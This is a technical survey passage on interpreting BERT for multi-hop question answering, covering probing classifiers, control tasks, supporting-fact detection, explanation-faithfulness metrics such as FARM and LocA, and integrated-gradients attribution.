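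Fine-tuning visibly changes how easily a probe can read the question type. From layer 5 onwards, the type is easier to read from the SQuAD model than from untuned BERT-base. SQuAD questions vary a great deal, and recognising that "when" calls for a date rules out most of a paragraph as a possible answer. Fine-tuning on bAbI made the type harder to read. Van Aken and colleagues suggest that a model can recognise the candidate answers in bAbI from the fixed structure of its sentences, so it has little need for question types.

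The researchers were surprised that the HotpotQA model showed no gain, since HotpotQA's questions are at least as varied as SQuAD's. Both this model and BERT-large without fine-tuning could solve the task in earlier layers, so the researchers suggest that BERT-large had already learned question types in pre-training. If so, fine-tuning could have improved the result only slightly.

A higher probe score after fine-tuning means that a question's type has become easier for a small classifier to extract from the hidden states. The network has not created information, since every hidden state is computed from the input and the question's words already determine its type. Easier extraction still matters because the span head is even simpler than the probe.

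### BERT's layers and the classical pipeline

Before neural networks became common, language software usually worked as a pipeline. One program labeled each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next worked out the grammar of the sentence, and later ones identified names, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues claim that BERT's layers represent these steps in the same order. If they are right, BERT processes text in a recognisable order even without training on questions, and the four phases described by van Aken and colleagues could be a continuation of it.

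Tenney and colleagues used eight edge-probing tasks on frozen, pre-trained BERT. Their probes did not read one layer at a time. Each received a weighted mixture of the layers, from the input vectors (layer 0) up to the last layer *L*:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ),

where h_i^(ℓ) is the hidden state of token *i* at layer *ℓ*, γ is a scale factor, and the weights s_ℓ are positive and sum to 1. The probe learns these weights along with its other parameters. Their centre of gravity, Σ_ℓ ℓ·s_ℓ, gives the average depth from which it draws.

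Their second measure asks how many layers a correct prediction needs. They trained a series of probes, the first with only layer 0 and each later one with one more layer to draw on. If Δ_ℓ is the gain in F1 from adding layer *ℓ*, the expected layer is

Σ_ℓ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, with ℓ running from 1 to L.

Suppose a probe scores 80 from the input vectors, 88 with layer 1 added, 90 with layer 2 and 92 with layer 3. The gains are 8, 2 and 2, and the expected layer is (1·8 + 2·2 + 3·2) / 12 = 1.5.

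On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The order was roughly the same in BERT-base and BERT-large, at similar depths relative to the top of the network. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order for BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and for a multilingual version, so the order is not unique to English.

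The order comes from averages, though, and the depth of each task is less settled. In BERT-large, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many examples early from shallow statistics and that only the hard ones need the higher layers. A task's expected layer therefore depends heavily on its share of easy examples. For example, a task with 90% of its examples solved at layer 2 and 10% at layer 20 has an average of 3.8. It seems to precede a task with every example solved at layer 5, even though its hard examples are solved 15 layers later.

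Some information also has no clear place in the sequence. For semantic relations, the mixing weights were nearly uniform, and the score kept improving up to the highest layers. The Dutch and multilingual models' weight curves had several peaks and valleys. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* concludes that no single layer contains everything important for a task.

Individual sentences can break this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes of Tenney and colleagues first classify *toronto* as a place. Once they identify it as the thing that someone smoked, the category changes to an organisation, the sports team. A strict pipeline would classify names first and then use them to work out roles, but here the role appears to correct the name's category. Part of the change could come from the probes rather than from BERT, because each step uses a separately trained probe.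 Still, the example shows why an average order does not establish a sequence of steps.

The pipeline also does not determine which fact the model uses first when it answers a multi-hop question, or whether it combines the facts at all. For example, *Emily is a wolf* and *Wolves are afraid of cats* both contain nouns, grammar and a relation, so both need the same stages.

### What training on SQuAD changes

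*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) ran the eight edge-probing tasks on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. It added a baseline that van Aken and colleagues lacked, a probe that reads only the input vectors, before any token has received information from its context. The table gives micro F1 for five of the tasks. Its last column divides the drop in F1 after fine-tuning on SQuAD by the original BERT's gain over this baseline.

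| Probe | Word vectors only | Pre-trained BERT | After SQuAD | Share of the layers' gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 89.63 | 96.19 | 95.23 | 15% |
| Coreference | 89.90 | 95.72 | 94.88 | 14% |
| Relations | 58.82 | 79.50 | 79.13 | 2% |
| Semantic roles | 79.30 | 92.87 | 89.97 | 21% |
| Dependencies | 79.88 | 95.45 | 92.96 | 16% |

Probe scores fell by 0.84 points for coreference, 0.37 for relations and 2.90 for semantic roles. Merchant and colleagues describe all such changes as small and comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, which is about 0.7 points either way. This is true of coreference and relations, but the loss for semantic roles is about four times that variation. A reader of the Emily story needs semantic roles to tell which animal is afraid of the other, the wolf or the cat. Probes can still read about four fifths of what the layers had added, so their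 main conclusion that fine-tuning does not wipe out what BERT knew about language holds.

The table also shows that a probe can score high even when BERT's layers add little. A coreference probe reaches almost 90 without any context, presumably because two mentions of the same thing often share words, and the layers add only about six points. For relations, the layers add more than 20 points, so that curve is a better measure of what BERT extracts from context.

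Probes test for particular properties and can miss other changes, so Merchant and colleagues also compared the models with representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels. For each layer, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens, first in pre-trained BERT and then in the fine-tuned model. The layer's score is the correlation between the two resulting lists, each with about 12.5 million similarities. If fine-tuning only rotated the whole space, every pair would keep its similarity and the score would be 1.

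On sentences from Wikipedia, the SQuAD model stayed close to pre-trained BERT through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Experiments with frozen and removed layers also suggest that fine-tuning mainly affects the upper layers. In layer 11, the single dimension that Timkey and van Schijndel found to dominate cosine similarity may also affect the similarity score used here.

Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's representations considerably more for questions and passages from SQuAD than for Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning seems to have more effect on how BERT processes the kind of input it was fine-tuned on than on how it processes other text. Edge-probing texts such as OntoNotes are not question-passage pairs, so small changes on them are weak evidence that little has changed in how the model processes a question and a context.

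Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, found losses in the upper layers with a different kind of probe. They averaged all the hidden states of a sentence and trained a linear classifier to detect, for example, swapped neighbouring words. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, BERT's accuracy on this task fell by an average of 0.54 points in layers 0 to 6 and 1.66 points in layers 7 to 12. In RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later variants of BERT, accuracy in the upper layers fell by about 3.1 points.

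They warn that such a loss does not necessarily mean the model has lost the information, which may still be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate. Gains are ambiguous too. Fine-tuning on a grammar task improved word-order probing when the probe read only the classification token, but most of the improvement disappeared when the probe averaged over all the tokens. At least part of the gain therefore came from gathering into one token information that was already spread over the sentence. This explanation is less likely to account for the question-type gain in the SQuAD model, because that probe already reads the whole question.

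### Distances between matching words

A probe that has no trained parameters avoids some of these problems. In *A Pairwise Probe for Understanding BERT Fine-Tuning on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether pairs of related words, one in the question and one in the paragraph, have more similar hidden states than other pairs. They compared pre-trained BERT-base with a version fine-tuned on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with Wikipedia pages as context.

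One of their questions is when "Locked Out of Heaven" came out. The answer sentence refers to the song only as "It", so the title and the pronoun form a matching pair. To score a layer, Cai and colleagues pair the title with every other word in the paragraph and count how many pairs are less similar than the matching one. If the paragraph has 100 other words and the pronoun is more similar to the title than 90 of them, the score is 90%. Random vectors would give about 50%.

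One study looked at five phenomena. Fine-tuning hardly changed how BERT handled synonyms and abbreviations, such as *rbc* for *red blood cells*, at any layer. It improved the handling of coreference, answer type (whether "when" goes with a date, for instance) and answer boundary, and the gap to pre-trained BERT widened after layer 5. Encouragingly, van Aken and colleagues also found a gain on question type that began at layer 5, using a different dataset and method.

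The two studies seem to disagree on coreference, because van Aken and colleagues found almost no effect of fine-tuning. Part of the explanation is that Cai and colleagues tested the model on the kind of text it was trained on, where Merchant and colleagues found the larger changes. The coreference pairs in Cai and colleagues' study also always involve the question and the answer sentence, whereas OntoNotes pairs are unrelated to any question.

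The two methods also measure different things. A trained probe tests whether some boundary separates the classes and can ignore directions that do not help, while a raw distance counts every direction. If fine-tuning moves two groups of tokens from 1 unit apart to 5, the distances change a great deal, but the accuracy of a probe that already separated the groups perfectly cannot improve.

Zhou and Srikumar observed this in BERT-base, which they fine-tuned to classify the functions of prepositions. Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could already separate the task's 40 labels on the data they examined. Fine-tuning still moved every label further from its nearest neighbour, by 5.29 units on average, but a probe's accuracy rose only from 87.75% to 89.58%. Fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging, which puts all prepositions in one class, moved all 40 labels closer together, and the probe's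 accuracy fell to 83.24%. The bAbI model's partial loss of question types could have a similar cause, if fine-tuning brought together questions that the model doesn't have to distinguish for bAbI.

The coreference gain of Cai and colleagues also has a simpler explanation. If the question moves towards the answer sentence here, as it does in the plots, the song title moves closer to every word in that sentence, including *It*, and ends up closer to *It* than words elsewhere in the paragraph are. The score would then rise even if the model had not resolved the pronoun. Comparing *It* only with other words in its own sentence, or with pronouns that refer to something else, would distinguish the two explanations. The same doubt applies to answer type, since a model that has found the answer may move it closer to the question word simply because it is the answer.

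The choice of distance matters as well. With cosine similarity, nearly all the higher layers did better than the lower ones, but with Euclidean distance the trend was different. Cai and colleagues put this down to the evaluation methods without going further. The geometry gives a reason. For two vectors *a* and *b* at an angle θ,

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| cos θ,

so Euclidean distance depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as the angle. Let the question word be (1, 0), its match (3, 0) and some unrelated word (0.8, 0.6). The match has a cosine of 1 and the unrelated word only 0.8. But the match is 2 units away and the unrelated word about 0.63, so Euclidean distance picks the wrong one. The PCA plots and k-means clusters of van Aken and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which means the steady improvement under cosine similarity does not directly support them.

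The boundary task is the least clear of the five. Cai and colleagues describe their method as training-free, yet this task has 10,000 training examples. It measures the scores the model outputs for each position, so it seems to test answer extraction itself, which a fine-tuned model should obviously do better.

### What the probe learns by itself

A trained probe can score highly on a task even when BERT has contributed very little. With enough capacity, the probe can learn the task from its training examples and use the hidden states only to identify the words.

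Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task assigns each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. In a control for part-of-speech tagging, *wolf* might always count as a verb and *Emily* always as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

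Suppose one probe scores 97% on real parts of speech and 92% on the random ones, and another scores 96% and 71%. Their selectivities are 97 − 92 = 5 points and 96 − 71 = 25 points. The second probe scores slightly lower on real parts of speech but gives better evidence about BERT, because it is much worse at memorising. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer ones at similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging. The multi-layer probes were more accurate on the harder task of predicting grammatical dependencies.

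Van Aken and colleagues used a two-layer probe and reported no control task, so the height of their curves is hard to interpret. The gap between the curves for the SQuAD model and untuned BERT is safer to interpret. The probe has the same form and training texts for both models, so its capacity to memorise should affect both about equally. This is another reason to give more weight to the change in question type than to the late peak in coreference.

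*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control tasks reliably measure a probe's selectivity. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective. The proposed explanation is that control tasks are based on the assumption that hidden states contain nothing that helps predict random labels. But the labels depend on the word, and hidden states contain information about which word they represent. A probe that reads this information very well will do well on the control task, so its selectivity will be low for a reason that has little to do with its capacity.

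*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Labels that a probe must memorise take more bits than labels that a simple rule can recover, even if the probe's final accuracy is the same. The paper reports that this measure removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

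*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents the 2019 formula as a standard check. Newer studies have adapted the random labels to their own problems. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state into another run will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Probes are scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they pick up information beyond position.

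BERT studies could use this control directly, because a probe that looks for important sentences might partly learn where such sentences tend to stand.

How a control assigns labels determines what it can rule out. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. When the task was to tell whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, the controls scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This rules out a probe that succeeds through position alone, but not one that receives the individual digits and counts the ones itself, because shuffled labels follow no rule that such a probe could apply to new sequences. Similarly, on multi-hop questions, a sufficiently powerful probe with access to *Emily is a wolf* and *Wolves are afraid of cats* might combine the two facts even if BERT had not.

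### Readable information that the model may not need

Even with a perfect control, a probe score would show only that information is available. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that finding a pattern does not reveal how the model uses it, and that failing to find one does not prove its absence. Merchant and colleagues found that their SQuAD model keeps most of its grammatical information, yet earlier error analyses had found that fine-tuned models often answer by simple pattern matching. They suggest that the model may retain the information without using it to make predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2020) examines the general case of models that encode a property their task does not require.

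Van Aken and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bAbI, whose questions about simple stories never require telling a company from a country. The entity probe, which has 18 categories, was still almost as accurate after fine-tuning. The question-type probe became less accurate, which van Aken and colleagues attribute to bAbI not needing that information either. Because the model kept one kind of unneeded information and partly lost another, whether information remains in the hidden states is a poor guide to whether the model uses it to find the answer *cats*.

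## How supporting facts and distractors are told apart

Van Aken and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify supporting facts from the hidden states of each sentence, the only one of their probes to use text from SQuAD, HotpotQA and bAbI. The probe's scores rise with layer depth in the models fine-tuned on SQuAD and bAbI. In the HotpotQA model, they hardly differ from those for BERT without fine-tuning, even though distractors matter most in HotpotQA. Other researchers have trained models to output supporting facts along with the answer. The facts and the answer can be inconsistent, so even a correct list of supporting facts does not show which sentences the model used to produce the answer.

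### The supporting-fact probe

The probe takes the pooled hidden states of one sentence as input. Whether that sentence is a supporting fact depends on the question as well as on the sentence's own words. *Wolves are afraid of cats* is a supporting fact if the question is about Emily, but a distractor if it is about Gertrude the mouse. The probe can classify both cases correctly only if attention has brought information about the question into the sentence's hidden states.

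The task differs by dataset. SQuAD has no labels for supporting facts, so the researchers treated the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact and left out contexts with only one sentence.

For the SQuAD and bAbI models, the score rises over successive layers, and the higher layers separate relevant from irrelevant sentences best. The HotpotQA model never reaches a high score, and in its first five layers the probe predicts only the more common label. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT does poorly on HotpotQA because it cannot identify the supporting facts.

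They add that the probe still reaches a decent accuracy in those five layers. A probe can do that by giving every sentence the more common label, but this doesn't produce a decent macro F1, the measure in their plots. In the Emily story, two of the eight sentences are supporting facts, so a probe that labels every sentence irrelevant is right 75% of the time. Its F1 is 0.86 for "irrelevant" (precision 0.75, recall 1) and 0 for "supporting". The macro F1 is the average of the two, 0.43, which is lower than the 0.47 expected from tossing a coin for each sentence. More generally, if the common label has a share *q* of the sentences, always predicting it gives a macro F1 of q / (1 + q), which is below 0.5.

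HotpotQA is probably even more lopsided. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 2.38 supporting facts among the 6.45 sentences of the two original paragraphs in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*. If distractor paragraphs are about as long, supporting facts make up roughly 18% of the sentences in van Aken and colleagues' trimmed contexts. Always answering "irrelevant" would then give 82% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.45.

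The low HotpotQA score fits the earlier finding that BERT does much better when it receives only the supporting facts. But the model still often finds the answer with distractors present. It may select the right sentences but encode that selection in a few tokens whose signal is lost in pooling. Or it may answer many questions without using the facts that people labeled as supporting. The probe cannot distinguish between these explanations.

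Models can learn to identify supporting facts. The recurrent baseline that Yang and colleagues trained to predict them reaches an F1 of 66.66 with all eight distractor paragraphs present. This F1 covers only the supporting sentences, so it is not comparable to the probe's macro F1. BERT's span head, however, is trained only on the answer, so fine-tuning does not directly train BERT to label the other sentences.

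### What the labels give away

On SQuAD, a high score may only mean that the probe is detecting the answer. Training the span head pushes the answer's hidden states away from those of other tokens, and the sentence containing the answer is by definition the supporting fact. A probe that detects these outlying states will therefore score higher towards the last layers, as van Aken and colleagues found. Leaving the answer's tokens out of the pooled vector would test this. If fine-tuned BERT then lost its advantage over untuned BERT, the probe had been detecting the answer.

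The same problem affects bAbI, where a question can have several supporting facts. Suppose a probe on the Emily story marks only *Wolves are afraid of cats*, because that sentence contains the answer. The probe misses *Emily is a wolf*, the fact needed for the first hop, but would still look successful, with a macro F1 of 0.79, because it gets the other seven sentences right.

The missing fact is also easy to find, because *Emily is a wolf* is the only sentence with the name from the question. A probe that marks the sentence with the name and the sentence with the answer gets a perfect score, regardless of how BERT arrived at *cats*. The templates also help rule out three of the six distractors, because every sentence of the form "X is a Y" with a different name is a distractor.

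A chain of three facts would be a better test. The first fact contains the name from the question and the last contains the answer, but the middle one may contain neither. If the probe could identify such middle facts, particularly in layers where the answer is not yet separated from the rest of the text, that would be much better evidence that BERT had connected the facts.

People chose HotpotQA's labels, which avoids the templates but introduces human judgement. Yang and colleagues found that crowdworkers agree less about supporting facts than about answers, and suggest the task may be more subjective. Position can also help the probe. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* that HotpotQA's supporting facts are biased towards the first sentence of their paragraph.

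The version of HotpotQA with only supporting sentences cannot be used for this test because every sentence has the same label. Van Aken and colleagues do not say which of their two HotpotQA models they probed. If it was the one fine-tuned on the support-only version, fine-tuning would not have trained it to reject distractors, so its similarity to untuned BERT would be unsurprising.

Van Aken and colleagues also claim that the plots show which facts a model treated as important, because the model matched these facts with the question. Their bAbI example is a problem for this claim, because the question joins only *Wolves are afraid of cats*. Either BERT used both facts and the match missed an important one, or BERT used only this fact and answered without following the chain, since it did not work out what Emily is. The probes support the weaker claim that the later layers of the SQuAD and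 bAbI models contain information that helps a classifier pick out the labeled sentences.

### When the question joins the wrong sentence

The plots might still help explain errors. In one SQuAD example, BERT wrongly answered "lectures". The question's tokens had moved close to the sentence containing that word, while the correct supporting fact did not stand out from the rest of the passage. Van Aken and colleagues conclude that BERT gave the wrong answer because it had matched the question with the wrong sentence in the early layers.

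This is plausible because the match appeared before the answer separated, but the same plot could have arisen in other ways. BERT may have favoured "lectures" from early on, perhaps because it was the right kind of word for the question, and this may have moved the question towards the sentence. Or the sentence may have shared words with the question, which could have caused both the match and the error.

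A researcher could test whether the match contributed to the error by changing the match while keeping the wrong sentence in the passage. Deleting the sentence would change the answer regardless of the match, because BERT cannot extract "lectures" from a passage that no longer contains it. Suppose the question joins the wrong sentence at layer 5. The researcher could reword that sentence, keeping its length, until the question joins the correct one instead. They could then copy the question's layer 5 hidden states from this run into the original run and let the remaining layers finish. If BERT now gave the correct answer, the match would have contributed to the error. If it still answered "lectures", the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the hidden states of the wrong sentence itself.

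The experiment would need a control, because disturbing the hidden states might by itself change the answer. Copying the question's states from a run where the question is still grouped with the wrong sentence should leave the answer as "lectures".

Van Aken and colleagues show one example and don't report how often such matches occur when BERT is right. If the question matched a wrong sentence in 25% of errors but also in 20% of correct answers, the match would explain few errors.

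### Training a model to name its facts

Researchers don't have to guess a model's supporting facts from a plot if the model has to output them. Mavi and colleagues call this explainable multi-hop question answering. Their definition requires a model to return the reasoning chain as well as the answer, but not to have used the chain to find the answer.

Yang and colleagues trained their HotpotQA baseline to predict supporting facts as well as answers. For each sentence, the network joins the vectors at the first and last positions, and a linear classifier uses the result to estimate the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact. They trained the network on the sum of the classifier's loss and the answer loss, so the two tasks share the lower layers.

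They score the two outputs separately and together. For each question, joint precision is the product of the precision for the answer and the precision for the facts, and joint recall is the corresponding product:

P_joint = P_answer · P_facts, R_joint = R_answer · R_facts.

Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of these two values. If a model gives exactly the right answer but selects only one of the two supporting facts, along with one irrelevant sentence, both products and the joint F1 are 0.5.

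The baseline's joint F1 is 40.86, well below its separate scores for answers and supporting facts. Training it to identify the supporting facts raised its answer F1 by about 2 points, while giving it only the true supporting facts as context raised it by nearly 11. Given only the two correct paragraphs, the model found supporting facts about as well as the crowdworkers did, but was still worse at finding the answer.

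These results are less surprising given the network's design. The supporting-fact classifier and the span head use some of the same vectors, but neither uses the other's decision, and the loss contains no penalty for disagreement between them. *Hierarchical Graph Network for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2019) describes a more elaborate model that also selects paragraphs and entities, but its final answer still comes from the span module alone.

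### Whether the named facts constrain the answer

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, examined the outputs of two such models by hand. They found what they call silent facts, which a model uses but does not list as support, and unused facts, which it lists although they are irrelevant to the answer. In their example, a model correctly answers 900,000 km² when asked for the area of the desert around Ghanzi, a town in Botswana. It lists the sentence placing Ghanzi in the Kalahari and another about the size of Ghanzi, but omits the sentence giving the desert's area. The joint F1 is 0.5, although a user cannot check the answer from the listed facts.

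They proposed two scores to measure such problems. The first, FARM, removes up to *k* of the named facts, runs the model again and counts the share of answers that change, c_rel. It then does the same with sentences that the model considered irrelevant, which gives c_irr, and combines the two:

FARM(k) = c_rel / (1 + c_irr).

The second score, LocA, measures where the answer is. If *I* answers lie inside the named facts, *O* lie outside, and there are *A* answers in total,

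LocA = I / (A + O).

Schuff and colleagues applied both scores to an improved version of the HotpotQA baseline and tried two ways to tie its answers to its facts. Their Select & Forget model first chooses the facts and then sets the encodings of all other sentences to zero before it looks for the answer. The other method adds a penalty to the loss,

J = p_a(1 − p_e)c_1 + (1 − p_a)p_e c_2 + (1 − p_a)(1 − p_e)c_3,

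where p_a is the model's probability for the correct answer and p_e its probability for the facts that people marked. If c_2 is larger than c_3, giving a wrong answer along with the facts for the right one costs more than giving a wrong answer with other facts. All values in the table are percentages, and the removal tests use up to four sentences.

| Measure | Baseline | Select & Forget | Penalty | Both |
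|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 | 63.56 | 60.60 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 79.34 | 80.07 | 75.60 | 77.53 |
| Answers that change without the named facts | 77.06 | 86.05 | 81.69 | 84.58 |
| Answers that change without other sentences | 16.39 | 13.91 | 11.41 | 10.36 |
| Answers inside the named facts | 67.48 | 71.68 | 72.60 | 76.32 |
| Answers outside the named facts | 11.55 | 1.53 | 6.89 | 1.01 |

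For about 23% of questions, the baseline gave the same answer after the researchers removed up to four of the facts it had named. Of the answers they could locate inside or outside the named facts, about 15% were outside. The named facts are therefore related to the baseline's answers but don't reliably explain them.

The removal test also probably makes the relation look closer than it is. If the named facts include the only sentence with the answer, removing that sentence forces an extractive model to change its answer, whether or not it followed a chain. Removing only the facts that do not contain the answer would be more informative. FARM can also give the same score to different results. It is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 if every answer changes after any removal, and 0.5 / (1 + 0) = 0.5 if half the answers change without the named facts and none change without other sentences. The two shares are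 therefore easier to interpret separately.

LocA has its own loophole, since a model that marks every sentence as a supporting fact gets a perfect score as long as its answers come from those sentences. The penalty seems to have pushed the model slightly toward marking more sentences. Recall of the supporting facts rose from 85.26% to 93.26%, but precision fell from 78.01% to 66.79%.

Select & Forget goes further, because the answer module no longer receives the encodings of the unselected sentences. Schuff and colleagues state that it therefore uses only information in the named facts. But recurrent and self-attention layers encode the context before the model removes anything, so the encoding of a selected sentence may already contain information from neighbouring sentences. This could be one reason why removing other sentences still changes 13.91% of the answers. BERT would have the same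 problem, because every layer mixes information between sentences. Preventing this would require running the answering model again on the text of the selected sentences alone. Even then, naming the right sentences would not show that the model had combined them.

### What users can judge from the facts

Schuff and colleagues showed each of 40 participants 25 questions, with answers and facts from either one model or the human labels. Participants judged whether answers were correct better with the two modified models than with the baseline, by 9.17% for Select & Forget and 10.79% for the penalty. They also accepted fewer wrong answers. They accepted fewer with models that had higher FARM and LocA scores, but more with models that had a higher answer F1. However, this comparison ranks only three models, and two unrelated rankings of three agree by chance one time in six.

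In a later, larger study, *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022), Schuff, Adel and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers rate the outputs of ten models from the HotpotQA leaderboard and five artificial ones built from the human labels. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. The correlation between joint F1 and the ratings also declined over time and sometimes became negative, although each 12-month period included only a few of the ten models.

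These ratings cannot show how a model reached its answer. Schuff and colleagues point out that users would find an explanation just as convincing if the model behind it were replaced with one that works differently. The problem also affects newer systems. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B, a current language model, wrote out its reasoning for maths problems, 33 of its 1,201 correct explanations were followed by wrong answers.

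### From sentences to single steps

Sentences are also a coarse unit for describing reasoning. One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of a musician who died just before the release of an album. One supporting fact states that *Return to Olympus* is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun. Answering the question requires knowing that Malfunkshun is a band, but not that this is its only album. A model can therefore select the right sentence without using the relevant part.

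Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, asked crowdworkers to write out the steps instead. Each step is a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity. For the Emily story, the steps would be ⟨Emily, is, wolf⟩ and ⟨wolves, are afraid of, cats⟩. The dataset covers 4,588 HotpotQA questions, with three derivations each because people word the same step differently. In a check of the development set, people could answer the question from 95.2% of the derivations without the original text.

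An algorithm scores a model's derivation by pairing the model's steps with those of the closest human derivation and measuring how similar the wording is. Precision is the total similarity of the best pairing divided by the number of steps the model gave, and recall is the same total divided by the number of steps in the human derivation. A model that gives only the wolf-and-cat step, word for word, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

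Inoue and colleagues tested two simple rules on the supporting sentences that people had marked. The first extracted every relation it could find and scored 16.5 F1. The second kept only the article title, the main verb and the phrase after it, and scored 55.4, compared with 75.6 for derivations written by people. Knowing the right sentences is therefore not enough to recover the derivation steps. But the second rule reached almost three quarters of the human score without using the question, so a fairly high score does not require reasoning.

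Later results confirm that reasoning steps are harder to predict than supporting sentences. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020), the baseline scored high on supporting sentences, but its scores for triples were the lowest of the three tasks on every type of question.

Ho and colleagues then trained BigBird, a relative of BERT for long texts, to predict the answer, the supporting sentences and the triples together. On the HotpotQA questions with R4C derivations, answer F1 rose from 66.4 to 69.4. Adding only the sentences gave 69.0 and adding only the triples gave 69.1, so adding both helped little more than adding either one. They found that correct triples contributed to a correct answer in only 37.5% of cases. The extra training also did not make the model better at answering the separate steps of a question, an improvement one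 would expect if it had learned to answer by going through them.

### Which sentences the answer depends on

Lee and colleagues avoided asking the model for its facts and changed the context instead. They used RoBERTa and began with the sentence containing the answer. They then added sentences one at a time, each time choosing the sentence *s* with the highest value of

P(a | q, E ∪ {s}) − P(a | q, D \ (E ∪ {s})),

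where *a* is the correct answer, *q* the question, *D* the whole passage and *E* the sentences chosen so far. The first term is the model's confidence when it sees only the chosen sentences, and the second is its confidence when it sees everything else. A sentence scores highly if the model is confident with it and loses confidence without it.

For a model trained on single paragraphs, the chosen sentences included 63.71% of the supporting facts that people had marked. The method starts from the answer sentence, which alone would account for about 42% of them, given 2.38 supporting facts per question and assuming people had marked it. That means the method found roughly a little over a third of the other supporting facts. The rest apparently had less influence on the answer than you would expect from the human labels.

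Lee and colleagues then trained a second model to be less confident when the context contained the answer but not the evidence for it. The sentences chosen for this model now included 86.59% of the marked facts, and about three quarters of the marked facts outside the answer sentence. The two models had the same architecture and dataset, but their answers depended on the marked facts to different degrees. People had still not marked about 39% of the sentences chosen for the second model.

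This method also has limits. A model may use a fact without depending on it if another sentence supplies the same information, and a few isolated sentences are an unusual input. But unlike a plot or a list of named facts, this method tests whether the model depends on a sentence. In the Emily story, the crucial sentence to remove would be *Emily is a wolf*. The model could still answer *cats*, but if it had relied on the first hop, it should become much less confident in that answer.

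## Where the question and the passage interact

BERT must relate the question to the passage in the layers below the span head, because the span head cannot compare them. Removing a sentence from the passage shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which layers relate it to the question. To find those layers, researchers have used attribution, which scores how much each word or hidden state contributed to an output, and ablation, which disables part of the network and measures the change in performance.

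On SQuAD, the ablations show that passage tokens need access to the question in some layer, but they do little to narrow down which one. BERT-base does almost as well when the question and passage interact only in its top three layers, and also when it has only about five layers, as long as researchers fine-tune it in that form. The attributions show that words shared with the question matter less in higher layers, which fits several accounts of how BERT finds the answer. Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that a single sentence can answer.

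### Integrated gradients at each layer

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, asked which passage words matter most at each layer of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD. The gradient of the answer's probability measures how much that probability changes when a hidden state changes slightly, but it is a poor guide to a word's importance when the model is confident. If the answer has probability p, the gradient with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a decisive word can have a gradient near zero.

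Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline *b*, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input *x*. The score of the input's *i*-th number is

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα,

where *f* is the output to explain and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Suppose f(x) = 2x until it reaches 1 and then stays at 1, with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The gradient at the input is 0. Along the path, it is 2 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 1 and the score is 1. This is exactly how much the output rose between the baseline and the input.

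Ramnath and colleagues apply the method at a given layer by treating the hidden states entering the layer as the input and the rest of the network as *f*. They use a vector of zeros as the baseline and average the gradient over 50 points on the path. (Their printed integral omits the factor x_i − b_i, but their algorithm includes it.) They then take the Euclidean norm of the 768 values for each passage word and rescale these norms to sum to 1 over the passage.

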